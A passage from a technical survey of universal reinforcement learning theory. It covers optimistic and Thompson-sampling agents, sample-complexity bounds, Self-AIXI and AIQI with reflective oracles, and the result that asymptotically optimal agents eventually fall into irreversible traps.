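Optimism can fail badly when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the class contains Dull and, for every $k$, an environment in which T starts to give reward 1 at step $k$. If the true environment is Dull, the agent presses T at step 1 and gets nothing. The environment in which T starts to give reward at step 2 is still consistent with the history, so the agent presses T again. Each failed press rules out a hypothesis, but there is always another one, so the agent keeps pressing T forever and never receives any reward.

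Sunehag and Hutter solve this by having the agent consider only a few environments at first and adding the others slowly. The designer sets a budget $N(t)$ that grows without limit. The agent adds the next environment on its list only if it has considered fewer than $N(t)$ environments so far and those under consideration have implied different prospects for the agent at fewer than $N(t)$ steps. For deterministic environments, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if $N(t)/t$ goes to zero. With a budget of $\sqrt t$, it wastes at most about 1,000 presses of T in the first million steps in Dull.

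A slower-growing budget allows fewer mistakes but takes longer to admit the true environment. If the true environment is number 1,000 on the list, a budget of $\sqrt t$ admits it at about step one million. A budget of $\log_2 t$ allows only about 20 mistakes in the first million steps once the true environment has been admitted, but it doesn't admit environment 1,000 until about step $10^{301}$, and nothing guarantees good behaviour before then.

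Sunehag and Hutter prove a weaker result for infinite lists of stochastic environments. They can't show that the share of bad steps goes to zero because, although the agent eventually tries every environment, nobody can say in advance how long a newly added one's predictions will differ from the others'.

If T pays with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, no list contains all the possibilities, but the agent can use a finite number of representatives. The distance between two environments can be defined as the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them after any history. Fifty evenly spaced probabilities are then enough to put every possibility within 0.01 of a representative. The true probability will usually lie between two of these, so the evidence may count against even the nearest one. Sunehag and Hutter's agent therefore also keeps all environments within a certain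 distance of those that pass the test, and reduces this distance as data accumulate.

Their 2012 paper measures distance by total variation over the entire future, which is too strict for its main example, Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states. Under this measure, two buttons that give a reward with probability 0.70 and 0.71 are as far apart as any two environments can be, because their long-run averages differ with certainty. Later papers avoid this problem by measuring differences in value instead.

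### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the other approach in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. In the version of Leike and colleagues, the agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior $w(\cdot\mid h_t)$.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, which is one effective horizon at a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero.

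In the two-button example, with the basic prior, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the agent makes a new draw every 44 steps. It draws Good with probability 0.1, so on average it draws Dull nine times first and presses S for 396 steps before it tries T. If the environment is Good, the agent loses about 158 units of reward through this delay and always presses T afterwards. If the environment is Dull, the first press of T rules out Good, but the agent doesn't make another draw until the period ends, so it may press T for all 44 steps and lose 26.4 units.

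Thompson sampling does much worse than the optimistic agent, which loses at most 0.6 units here, but unlike that agent it takes the prior into account. If the probability of Good were one in a million, Thompson sampling would wait about 44 million steps on average before trying T. Moving probability from Dull to Trap doesn't change this delay, because pressing S is the best policy in both. A dogmatic prior can therefore only delay exploration, as long as Good keeps some weight.

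### Why sampling works

Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The result holds even in noisy environments and for any discount function.

AIXI can fail because it may never follow the informed agent's policy, so its estimate of that policy's value can stay wrong. The Thompson-sampling agent $\pi_T$ occasionally draws the true environment and then follows the informed agent's policy, so on-policy prediction covers that policy too.

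The proof first uses the fact that the posterior weights converge with probability 1. After some time, nearly all the weight is on a finite set of environments whose weights hardly change any more. Let $w_{\min}$ be a positive number that none of these weights ever falls below. For any environment $\nu$ in the set, the agent draws $\nu$ in two successive periods with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$, and two periods are enough to cover a full horizon from any step in the first. Write $D(\mu^\pi,\rho^\pi)$ for the total variation distance between the forecasts of $\mu$ and $\rho$ over that horizon if the agent follows $\pi$. Then

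$$D(\mu^{\pi_T},\rho^{\pi_T})\ge w_{\min}^2\,D(\mu^{\pi_\nu^*},\rho^{\pi_\nu^*})$$

For example, if $w_{\min}$ is 0.1, a disagreement of 0.5 about the informed agent's policy produces a disagreement of at least 0.005 about the agent's own policy.

By the convergence of on-policy forecasts, nearly all the posterior weight moves to environments that agree with the truth about what follows from $\pi_T$. The left-hand side therefore goes to zero for almost any $\rho$ that the agent is likely to draw, so the disagreement about $\pi_\nu^*$ must go to zero too. Applying this to the optimal policies for $\mu$ and for $\rho$ gives

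$$V_\mu^*=V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*}\le V_\rho^*=V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*}\approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}$$

So with high probability, the agent's policy is nearly optimal in the true environment, even though the environment it sampled may not be the true one.

The agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each environment it draws for a whole period. In the counterexample of Leike and colleagues, one press of T loses reward, and a second press in a row makes up for the loss only if a lock has opened. The class contains an environment for every step at which the lock might open. If the lock never opens, environments in which it opens later always remain possible, so the agent keeps drawing one of them and pressing T twice. With a discount of 0.9, its value between the two presses is at least 0.045 below the best possible, and with probability 1 this happens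 infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expected that an agent making a new draw at every step could avoid the problem under strong assumptions about the discount. They left open whether their own version is weakly asymptotically optimal.

### How it compares with Bayes-optimality

An agent can be asymptotically optimal in mean while behaving almost exactly like AIXI. The universal class contains its own mixture, so a designer can give the mixture a prior weight of 0.99. Evidence never changes this weight, because the mixture's forecasts are always the average of all the forecasts. The agent then acts Bayes-optimally in 99 out of 100 periods, and it draws other environments often enough for the theorem to hold.

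The Bayes-optimal agent can also lose less than agents that act on one hypothesis at a time. Suppose there are 1,001 buttons. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the remaining 999 pay 0. At a discount of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first button and loses 0.01 per step. The first button is not the best one in any environment in the class, and each environment has a different best button, so the Thompson-sampling agent tries about 500 buttons on average before it finds the right one. Even if it spent only one step on each, it would lose about 500 units, and the Bayes-optimal agent would take 50,000 steps to lose that much. The optimistic agent searches in the same way.

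Both agents give up a great deal of reward for a very small improvement, because they act as if their current hypothesis were certain. The Bayes-optimal agent allows for the possibility that a hypothesis is wrong, and for this class it clearly makes the better choice unless one cares about the very distant future. Its advantage depends on a sensible prior, as the results on dogmatic priors show.

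### From optimality in mean to low regret

Because the Thompson-sampling agent is optimal in mean, it also has sublinear regret in recoverable environments, where past mistakes eventually stop mattering.

The proof by Leike and colleagues, which works for any agent that is optimal in mean, compares the agent with the policy that collects the most reward in the first $m$ steps. In a recoverable environment, both eventually reach histories with equally good prospects on average, and optimality in mean ensures that the agent makes nearly full use of its own. From some step $t_0$ on, the discounted average of the rival's lead in expected reward therefore stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$. To turn this into a statement about undiscounted rewards, let $d_t$ be the rival's lead at step $t$. A lemma then limits the average lead:

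$$\frac{d_1+\cdots+d_m}{m}\le\varepsilon+\frac{t_0}{m}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}$$

For large $m$, the right-hand side is only slightly more than $\varepsilon$ if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. With the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the horizon at step one million is about 9,200, so the regret per step is at most about 0.02 plus $t_0/m$. The theorem gives no bound on $t_0$, so it doesn't provide a rate.

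The lemma requires discount weights that are positive and never increase. If some steps had weight 0, the agent could waste them without affecting its value, although each would count fully towards regret. Weights that alternated between high and low would cause a similar problem. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life on exploration.

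Few environments are recoverable under geometric discounting, but many more are if the horizon grows. Leike and colleagues point out that these include every finite partially observable Markov decision process in which the agent can always get from one state to another, except for states it soon leaves for good under any policy. In environments that aren't recoverable, even an agent that knows everything can have linear regret, because discounting may lead it to take a reward now that makes it lose more reward later.

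### How long learning takes

Asymptotic results do not bound the number of mistakes an agent makes. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) count the steps at which an agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. The sample complexity is a bound that this count exceeds with probability less than $\delta$ in every environment in the class.

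Their agent, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), works with $N$ stochastic environments. At each step it considers the policies that are optimal for some remaining environment, and finds the one whose value differs most between two remaining environments. If the difference is more than $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward with the two environments' predictions. Otherwise it takes one step of the optimal policy for the first remaining environment. It removes an environment when that environment's accumulated prediction errors are too large to be due to chance. Since a history never repeats, MERL can't estimate the probabilities of single transitions, so it tests only predictions of total reward.

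Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, the sample complexity of MERL is at most of the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\,\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

where value is again the unnormalised sum. Lattimore and colleagues show that no agent can improve on this in general by more than logarithmic factors. In their hardest case, one of $N$ actions is slightly better than the others, so an agent has to test each of them many times to find it. The later version of BayesExp with a deadline has nearly the same formula, but its constants are far smaller. For two environments, a discount of 0.9, a gap of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the bound for MERL is more than a trillion steps, compared with about 30 million for BayesExp. With the same settings, MERL presses T about 1,230 times in Dull before it removes Good, while the optimistic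 agent for deterministic environments presses it once.

Sunehag and Hutter combined optimistic choices with MERL's test for removing environments, so that the agent doesn't explore options that could never be the best. They could prove a matching bound only for an agent that maximizes just the next reward, and they conjectured that the bound also holds for longer horizons.

If a finite number of representatives can cover an infinite class, that number replaces $N$. No agent has a finite sample complexity for the class of all computable environments, because the class includes environments that require passwords of any length. For any proposed limit, some password length allows so many possible passwords that the agent will almost certainly still be searching when it reaches the limit.

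### Much faster rates in Markov decision processes

Even for finite Markov decision processes, treating each environment as a separate hypothesis gives bounds too large to be useful. Lattimore and colleagues note that the number of representatives, and with it the bound, grows exponentially with the number of states. Leike reports a bound for these processes that has almost the same form as MERL's, but with the number of possible transitions in place of $N$. With ten states and two actions, that number is at most 200. As with laws, what the agent learns about one transition applies to every environment that contains it.

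Posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, also benefits from this structure. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study it in episodes of $H$ steps, after each of which the agent returns to the same starting state. At the start of each episode the agent draws a process from its posterior, and it follows the optimal policy for that process until the episode ends. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, they prove that for any prior the expected regret is at most of the order of

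$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best rate that any method can achieve in the worst case. The earlier bound for arbitrary priors was larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$, even though it assumed that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode.

Suppose there are ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode. Over a million episodes, the first term is about 141,000 and the second is 20,000, out of a possible total reward of 10 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are not small. Even if every transition were deterministic, there would be $10^{200}$ different environments of this size, so a bound proportional to that number would be useless.

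The first step of the proof also explains how sampling is related to optimism. Let $M$ be the true process and $M_k$ the one that the agent draws for episode $k$, with optimal policy $\pi_k$. Given the data so far, both have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret in the episode is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_M^*-V_M^{\pi_k}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[V_{M_k}^{\pi_k}-V_M^{\pi_k}\right]$$

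The right-hand side is the difference between the reward that the agent's hypothesis predicts for the policy the agent follows and the reward the agent receives by following it. An optimistic agent loses no more than this difference, because its prediction is never below the true optimum. A sampling agent's prediction can be too low in any one episode but is right on average. In both cases, an agent that loses much reward also receives less than it predicted, which is evidence against its hypothesis.

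This result bounds the average regret when the true environment is drawn from the prior. Regret in an environment with little prior weight can therefore be much higher than the bound, as it would be in Good if Good's prior probability were one in a million. The theorem of Leike and colleagues applies to each environment in the class separately but gives no rate.

The fast rates also depend on the agent observing its current state. For finite processes with hidden states, Lattimore and colleagues cite sample-complexity bounds that grow exponentially and cannot be substantially improved.

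## Agents that predict their own returns or actions

The optimistic agent and the Thompson-sampling agent avoid averaging over environments, but each must still compute an optimal policy for the environment it has picked. Two recent agents avoid that computation by applying induction to their own behaviour. They predict how much reward would follow each possible action if they then behaved as usual, and take the action with the highest prediction. Each choice slightly improves the agent's behaviour, which the agent then learns to predict. These small improvements are meant to add up to an optimal policy.

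### Self-AIXI

Game-playing programs such as MuZero search ahead for good moves and train a model to predict what the search will find, which makes later searches easier. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces an agent called Self-AIXI, which replaces the search entirely with prediction.

Besides the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments, Self-AIXI has a mixture $\zeta$ over a class of policies:

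$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The agent treats its own past actions as data, so a policy gains weight when it gave those actions a higher probability than the mixture did. Write $Q_\xi^\zeta(h_t,a)$ for the value, in the mixture $\xi$, of taking action $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI's policy is

$$\pi_S(h_t)=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h_t,a)$$

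Self-AIXI's formula takes a maximum only at the present step, whereas AIXI's also takes one at every future step. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions the same way it predicts percepts.

The change affects the value of information. With the basic prior and a discount of 0.99, AIXI tries T at once, because it will stay with T if the reward is 1. Self-AIXI values trying T as highly only if it predicts that it would stay. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to staying with T after a reward of 1, and suppose it otherwise expects to return to S permanently. Trying T is then worth about $0.595+0.0396\,q$, which exceeds 0.6, the value of always choosing S, only if $q$ is above 0.126.

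Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI nevertheless comes to perform as well as AIXI by the standard of the mixture, on the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces. For every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\left[V_\xi^*(h_t)-V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h_t)\right]\to0$$

The proof assumes that the policy class contains $\pi_S$. Domination then works for policies as it does for environments, so $\zeta$ learns to predict what the agent will do. Once $\zeta$ has learned this, the best single action is hardly better than what $\zeta$ predicts, because the agent already takes the best action.

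The remaining step is to show that a policy which cannot be improved by changing one action is close to the best policy. This is false in general, so Catt and colleagues add a condition, which they call being "sensible off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)=V_\xi^*(h)-V_\xi^\zeta(h)$ be the shortfall of the predicted behaviour. On average, the shortfall after the worst action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. If one changed action can gain at most $\beta$, the total shortfall is then at most

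$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

and it goes to zero with $\beta$. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes, but they don't prove it for any class.

Extending the Self-AIXI results from the mixture to the true environment requires further assumptions. For Self-AIXI to match AIXI's value in the true environment, the mixture's forecasts for AIXI's policy must become accurate on histories that Self-AIXI has produced, which is again off-policy prediction. The Self-AIXI version of the self-optimising theorem also assumes that the predicted behaviour does nearly as well in the mixture as the policies known to succeed. The Self-AIXI paper reports finding no interesting classes that meet all the theorem's conditions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise claims convergence to AIXI's performance only "under suitable conditions".

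### A habit that never corrects itself

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) call the off-policy condition technical and slightly unnatural, and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee credit Cole Wyeth with pointing out in 2025 that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions.

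The two-button example shows that convergence can fail without the condition. The basic prior and the discount of 0.99 stay the same, and the policy mixture contains just two policies. One is the policy that Self-AIXI actually follows. The other presses S except for random slips, which are very rare and become rarer over time. After a slip, it goes back to S whatever it observed.

When Self-AIXI considers pressing T, it conditions on an action that its own policy never takes here. This eliminates that policy from the mixture and leaves only the slipping policy, so the agent predicts that it would go back to S even after a reward of 1. With $q$ close to 0, trying T is worth 0.595, so the agent presses S, and it makes the same comparison at every later step. Its forecasts of its own actions are almost perfect, but its value in the mixture stays at 0.6, while AIXI's is 0.635.

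Self-AIXI's forecast of what would follow a press of T is wrong. If it pressed T and received a reward of 1, it would find that pressing T again was worth 0.604 and would keep pressing it. It never presses T, so it never gets this evidence. The off-policy condition excludes this case because the shortfall is 0.0346 after S and 0.04 after T, a ratio of 1.16, and the condition allows a ratio of at most 1.01 at this discount.

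Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions, so it can have a dogmatic prior about itself as well as about its environment. AIXI can have a dogmatic prior only about its environment, because it chooses its later actions and doesn't have to predict them.

Wyeth and colleagues observe that a formula in the original paper weights the policies by their posteriors before the current action and so fails to update on that action. They think this is probably a mistake. Under that formula, pressing T in the example would not eliminate the agent's own policy, but the agent would still never try T if the slipping policy had more than about 87 per cent of the weight.

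### AIQI: predicting returns directly

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), is model-free, meaning that it has no model of its environment. It predicts a single number for each action, the discounted reward that will follow. Most agents in practical use are model-free, but before AIQI, all the established optimal agents for general environments used models.

The number is the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ equally spaced levels:

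$$z_t=\frac1M\left\lfloor M\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\right\rfloor$$

A Bayesian mixture $\psi$ over return predictors gives each level a probability $\psi(z\mid h_t a)$. At every step AIQI does the following:

1. For each action $a$, it computes the expected return $\hat Q(h_t,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h_t a)$.
2. With probability $1-\tau$, it takes the action with the highest expected return.
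3. With probability $\tau$, it picks an action uniformly at random.

The predictor learns from past returns paired with the actions that led to them. A return can't be inserted into the history right after its action, because the return for step $t-1$ includes rewards up to step $t+H-2$, which haven't arrived by step $t$. The last $H-1$ returns are therefore always missing. Kim and Lee insert a return only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, so that the previous return in the series is complete when the predictor forecasts the next one.

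A single series of this kind would give forecasts only once every $N$ steps, so AIQI uses $N$ predictors in rotation, with their insertions staggered by one step. Every predictor receives all actions and percepts, but only its own share of the returns.

### Three steps to near-optimality

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With probability 1, the gap between its value and the best possible value eventually stays below any number greater than $\varepsilon$. Because AIQI takes random actions, the theorem that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal does not apply to it.

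First, the return predictions converge. If the mixture gives positive weight to the correct predictor, it dominates that predictor, so its forecasts converge along the agent's own history. AIQI takes each of its $|\mathcal A|$ actions with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$, so any sequence of $\ell$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^\ell$. A serious error in predicting what follows such a sequence would therefore cause an error in the on-policy forecast, reduced by at most that factor. As the on-policy error goes to zero, so does the error after every sequence of up to $N-H$ actions. The limit is $N-H$ because the last inserted return must be complete when the sequence begins, so $N$ has to be larger than $H$.

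Second, the one-step gap shrinks. This gap is the most that AIQI could gain by changing its present action and then continuing as usual:

$$\delta_1(h)=\max_a Q_\mu^\pi(h,a)-V_\mu^\pi(h)$$

AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and its predictions are nearly right, so any shortfall in its return comes mostly from rounding, the cut-off at $H$ steps and random actions. This also holds on average after detours.

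Third, the total gap $\delta_\infty=V_\mu^*-V_\mu^\pi$ follows from the one-step gaps. For a suitable action $a'$,

$$\delta_\infty(h)\le\delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\delta_\infty(ha'e')\right]$$

Applying this inequality to its own right-hand side $L=N-H+1$ times leaves a discounted sum of one-step gaps plus a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$. Catt and colleagues needed their off-policy condition at this step to control the shortfall after actions the agent doesn't take. Kim and Lee use random exploration instead.

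For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the theorem requires these settings:

| Setting | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most 0.001 |
| Return levels $M$ | at least 1,000 |
| Horizon $H$ | 66 steps |
| Period $N$ | at least 104 steps |

The remainder uses at most 0.02 of the permitted gap of 0.1. Rounding, the cut-off and random actions together use at most 0.06, which leaves 0.02 for prediction errors.

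That last part requires extremely accurate on-policy forecasts. With two buttons, a particular button has only a 1/2,000 chance of being pressed against the forecast, and the proof has to cover detours of up to 38 steps. To keep the errors within 0.02, the proof requires the on-policy forecasts to be within about $5\times10^{-130}$ of the truth in total variation. The theorem gives no limit on how long it takes to reach this accuracy.

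In the two-button example the agent needs far less. While S looks better, AIQI presses T about once in 2,000 steps. In Dull, it loses about 300 units of reward this way over a million steps, and it keeps losing reward at this rate forever because $\tau$ never falls. In Good, AIQI takes 2,000 steps on average to first press T and loses about 800 units, compared with 158 for Thompson sampling under the basic prior. Pressing T then gives a return of about 0.64, even if the agent goes straight back to S, compared with 0.6 for S alone. Once the predictor has learned this difference, AIQI presses T.

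Improving a later action in a plan can also lead AIQI to improve earlier ones. Suppose that T gives a reward of 0 on the first press of a run and 1 on every further press. A first press followed by S has a return of only 0.54, so AIQI avoids T, and it presses T twice in a row by chance only about once in four million steps. Once it learns that a second press is rewarded, it continues every run that a random press starts. The return after a first press then rises to about 0.9, and AIQI learns to start runs deliberately.

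Adding the same random exploration also fixes Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee show that the agent then comes within a tolerance that depends on $\tau$. Their result doesn't need the off-policy condition, but the agent's policy class must contain its own policy. In the example with the slips, a press of T no longer rules out the agent's own policy, because that policy now gives T a probability of 1/2,000 at every step. The slipping policy gives T an ever smaller probability, so a late press of T is strong evidence for the agent's own policy. The agent therefore correctly predicts that it would make use of a reward of 1.

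### The grain of truth and reflective oracles

Both repaired agents still rely on a circular assumption. The return after pressing T depends on what AIQI will do next, which depends on its predictor $\psi$. The correct return predictor is therefore defined in terms of $\psi$, but $\psi$ has to be a mixture that contains that predictor. Mixing all computable predictors doesn't help, because the mixture is incomputable and an agent that uses it may itself be outside the class.

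Economists met the same problem in games. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to how the others actually play. But if all the players are Bayesian, how each one plays depends on its own prior about the others. The problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to priors over that class. Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one example is the set of policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or for ever, and defect permanently after any defection. The best response to any prior over these policies is also in the set.

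Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve the problem for a very large class. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, possibly itself, outputs a given symbol with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$.

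The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. For example, a program might ask whether it will itself press S with probability greater than one half, then press T if the answer is yes and S if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program presses S with probability exactly one half, and the answer is consistent. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently. If a program might run forever without output, the oracle assigns the probability of that happening to the possible outputs.

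A program with access to the oracle can estimate any such probability by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and ten questions determine it to within a thousandth. The program can therefore estimate the forecasts of a mixture over all programs with access to the same oracle, and can choose the better of two actions. Estimates alone never show that two actions are exactly equal in value, so the program uses the oracle's answer to choose, and that answer may be random in a tie. This is why Kim and Lee let AIQI break ties randomly. AIQI is then a program with oracle access, and the correct return predictor is in the class if such a program can also estimate the environment. Wyeth and colleagues show in the same way that Self-AIXI belongs to its own policy class, which establishes the first of the two assumptions in the original proof.

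Several theorems had seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar's, from 1997 and 2005, assume roughly that for every randomised policy, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised policy is reasonably likely to take. The oracle class lacks such a counterpart for some policies, because a program can use the oracle to act against every deterministic program in turn. In a theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, each player's rewards change by small random amounts, so two actions almost never have exactly equal value and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind.

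If the grain-of-truth condition holds, the single-agent theorems also apply to games, since each player can treat the others as part of its environment. If every player is an AIQI agent with suitable settings, the players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove a similar result for Thompson sampling in unknown games, with convergence in probability.

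Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. The assumption that all players use the same oracle is harder to defend than the oracle itself. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify for separate players, but sensible for an agent that predicts only itself and its environment.

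### Optimal in the truth and in the mixture

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the mixture $\xi$. This seems to conflict with Orseau's theorem, which implies that no agent can be both Bayes-optimal and asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Write $g_\nu$ for the gap between the best possible value in an environment $\nu$ and AIQI's own value there, and $g_\xi$ for the same gap in the mixture. Because a policy's value in the mixture is a weighted average,

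$$g_\xi(h_t)\le\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_t)\,g_\nu(h_t)$$

With probability 1, the gap eventually falls to about $\varepsilon$ in every environment that keeps some posterior weight in the limit, and the other environments together have almost no weight left. The same argument works for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent.

This is consistent with Orseau's theorem, which is about agents that are exactly Bayes-optimal from the first step. AIQI is nearly Bayes-optimal only in the limit, and only on histories that it has produced itself. At a discount of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never presses T, but AIQI eventually does, even though T is suboptimal under the mixture at that point. If the environment is Good, T is optimal from then on under both the mixture and the true environment. The Bayes-optimal agent also remains optimal under the mixture, but it has pressed only S, so the mixture is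 still wrong about T. Approaching Bayes-optimality is therefore a much weaker property than having it from the start, and it allows exploration that a Bayes-optimal agent would reject.

### Learning from somebody else's data

AIQI predicts the return that follows an action under whichever policy produced its data. If that policy is AIQI's own, choosing the action with the highest predicted return improves the policy. If the data come from another policy, AIQI learns how well that policy does after each action, which may be weak evidence of how well AIQI could do.

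Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way, using an environment that can be illustrated with a smaller version. In each episode, the agent presses T or S at each of two steps and receives a reward only at the end. Pressing T twice gives a reward of 1, T followed by S gives 0, and starting with S gives 0.3 whatever comes next. The policy that produced the data starts with T and S equally often, but after a first T it presses T again only 15 per cent of the time. The average reward in the data is therefore 0.15 for episodes that start with T and 0.3 for those that start with S. AIQI learns these averages correctly, so it starts with S and receives 0.3 per episode, although pressing T twice would give it 1.

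After a first press of T, AIQI would press T again, because the data also show that this yields 1. But it forecasts the return from the first press as if the other policy would choose the second. AIXI avoids this problem because it learns from the same data what each pair of presses yields and works out the best pair. The self-optimising theorem guarantees this whenever some policy could succeed after such data.

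### Predicting actions and percepts together

Self-AIXI keeps separate mixtures for its actions and percepts. It may seem simpler to use one universal predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and treat the agent as part of the world it predicts. Each hypothesis is then a complete universe that combines an environment with a policy.

An agent that predicts its own actions with a joint mixture can lose AIXI's guarantee that forecasts converge for the actions it takes. AIXI's mixture takes actions as given, so they don't affect an environment's weight, but in a joint mixture a hypothesis also loses weight when it predicts the agent's actions badly. Suppose that one of two buttons, T, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and that the agent always presses T. The first hypothesis has the correct environment but gives each button a 0.5 chance of being pressed.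 The second predicts the agent's actions perfectly but wrongly puts T's chance of reward at 0.5. At each step, the reward favours the first hypothesis by 0.28 bits on average, and the action favours the second by 1 bit. After 100 steps, the second hypothesis is ahead by about 72 bits, and the agent still forecasts a 0.5 chance of reward from T, even though it presses T at every step.

A mixture that also contained the correct environment paired with the correct policy would recover. A universal predictor contains this pair if both parts are computable, but a policy that plans with a universal predictor generally isn't computable. When it isn't, the convergence theorem doesn't apply, even in an environment this simple. AIXI needs only its environment to be in the class, whereas a joint predictor also needs a grain of truth for its own behaviour.

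Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports finding no solid proof of the common belief that AIXI can't work as an agent embedded in its world. He and Hutter found both positive and negative results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to include the agent's own universe in the hypothesis class, which restores convergence for joint prediction.

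Such an agent can still choose differently from AIXI, because it treats its own action as evidence about everything else. If two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate too, so it may cooperate where classical game theory recommends defection. The convergence theorems don't establish whether this is a flaw or an advantage, which depends on one's theory of rational choice.

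## Environments where a mistake can be permanent

The exploring agents of the earlier sections learn about T by pressing it, even if the true environment is Trap. Every policy then earns 0 from that point on, so there is no gap between the agents' value and the optimal value, and they pass their tests of asymptotic optimality. An agent that always presses S keeps earning 0.6 per step in Trap, but it fails all three tests because it would also press S forever in Good.

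An agent can't tell Good from Trap before it first presses T, so better timing doesn't help. To pass any of the tests in Good, it has to press T eventually with probability 1, so it does the same in Trap. If the class contains both environments, every asymptotically optimal agent ends up in the trap.

### Trying everything

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove a far more general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. If a situation recurs infinitely often and a program can recognise it from the history, then for any computable deterministic policy $\pi$ and any number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow $\pi$ for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

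The proof resembles the 2011 argument against deterministic policies, in which the agent would have found a reward if it had tested once more. Let $m=1$ and suppose that the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes in this situation exactly $n-1$ times. Some computable environment $\nu$ matches the true one until the agent does so an $n$th time, and from then on every reward is 1. The situation keeps recurring, and each time the agent could get a value of 1 in $\nu$ by taking the prescribed action, but it doesn't. Its percepts are the same in both environments, so its value is also the same. If that value stays below 1 by some fixed amount, it doesn't converge to the optimal value in $\nu$, so the agent isn't strongly optimal. The argument extends to larger $m$ by induction, because an agent that completes $m-1$ steps infinitely often, but $m$ steps only $n-1$ times, stops one step short of the same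 reward infinitely often.

The argument needs the agent's value in the true environment to stay below 1, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V_\mu^\pi(h_t)<1\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

The assumption allows rewards of 1 to recur forever, as long as they don't fill nearly the whole effective horizon. Dull and Trap satisfy it, since no policy in either environment is worth more than 0.6, but Good does not. An agent that already receives 1 at every step has nothing to gain from further experiments, yet the existing asymptotically optimal agents still try everything because of the way they explore.

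### Destroyed or incapacitated

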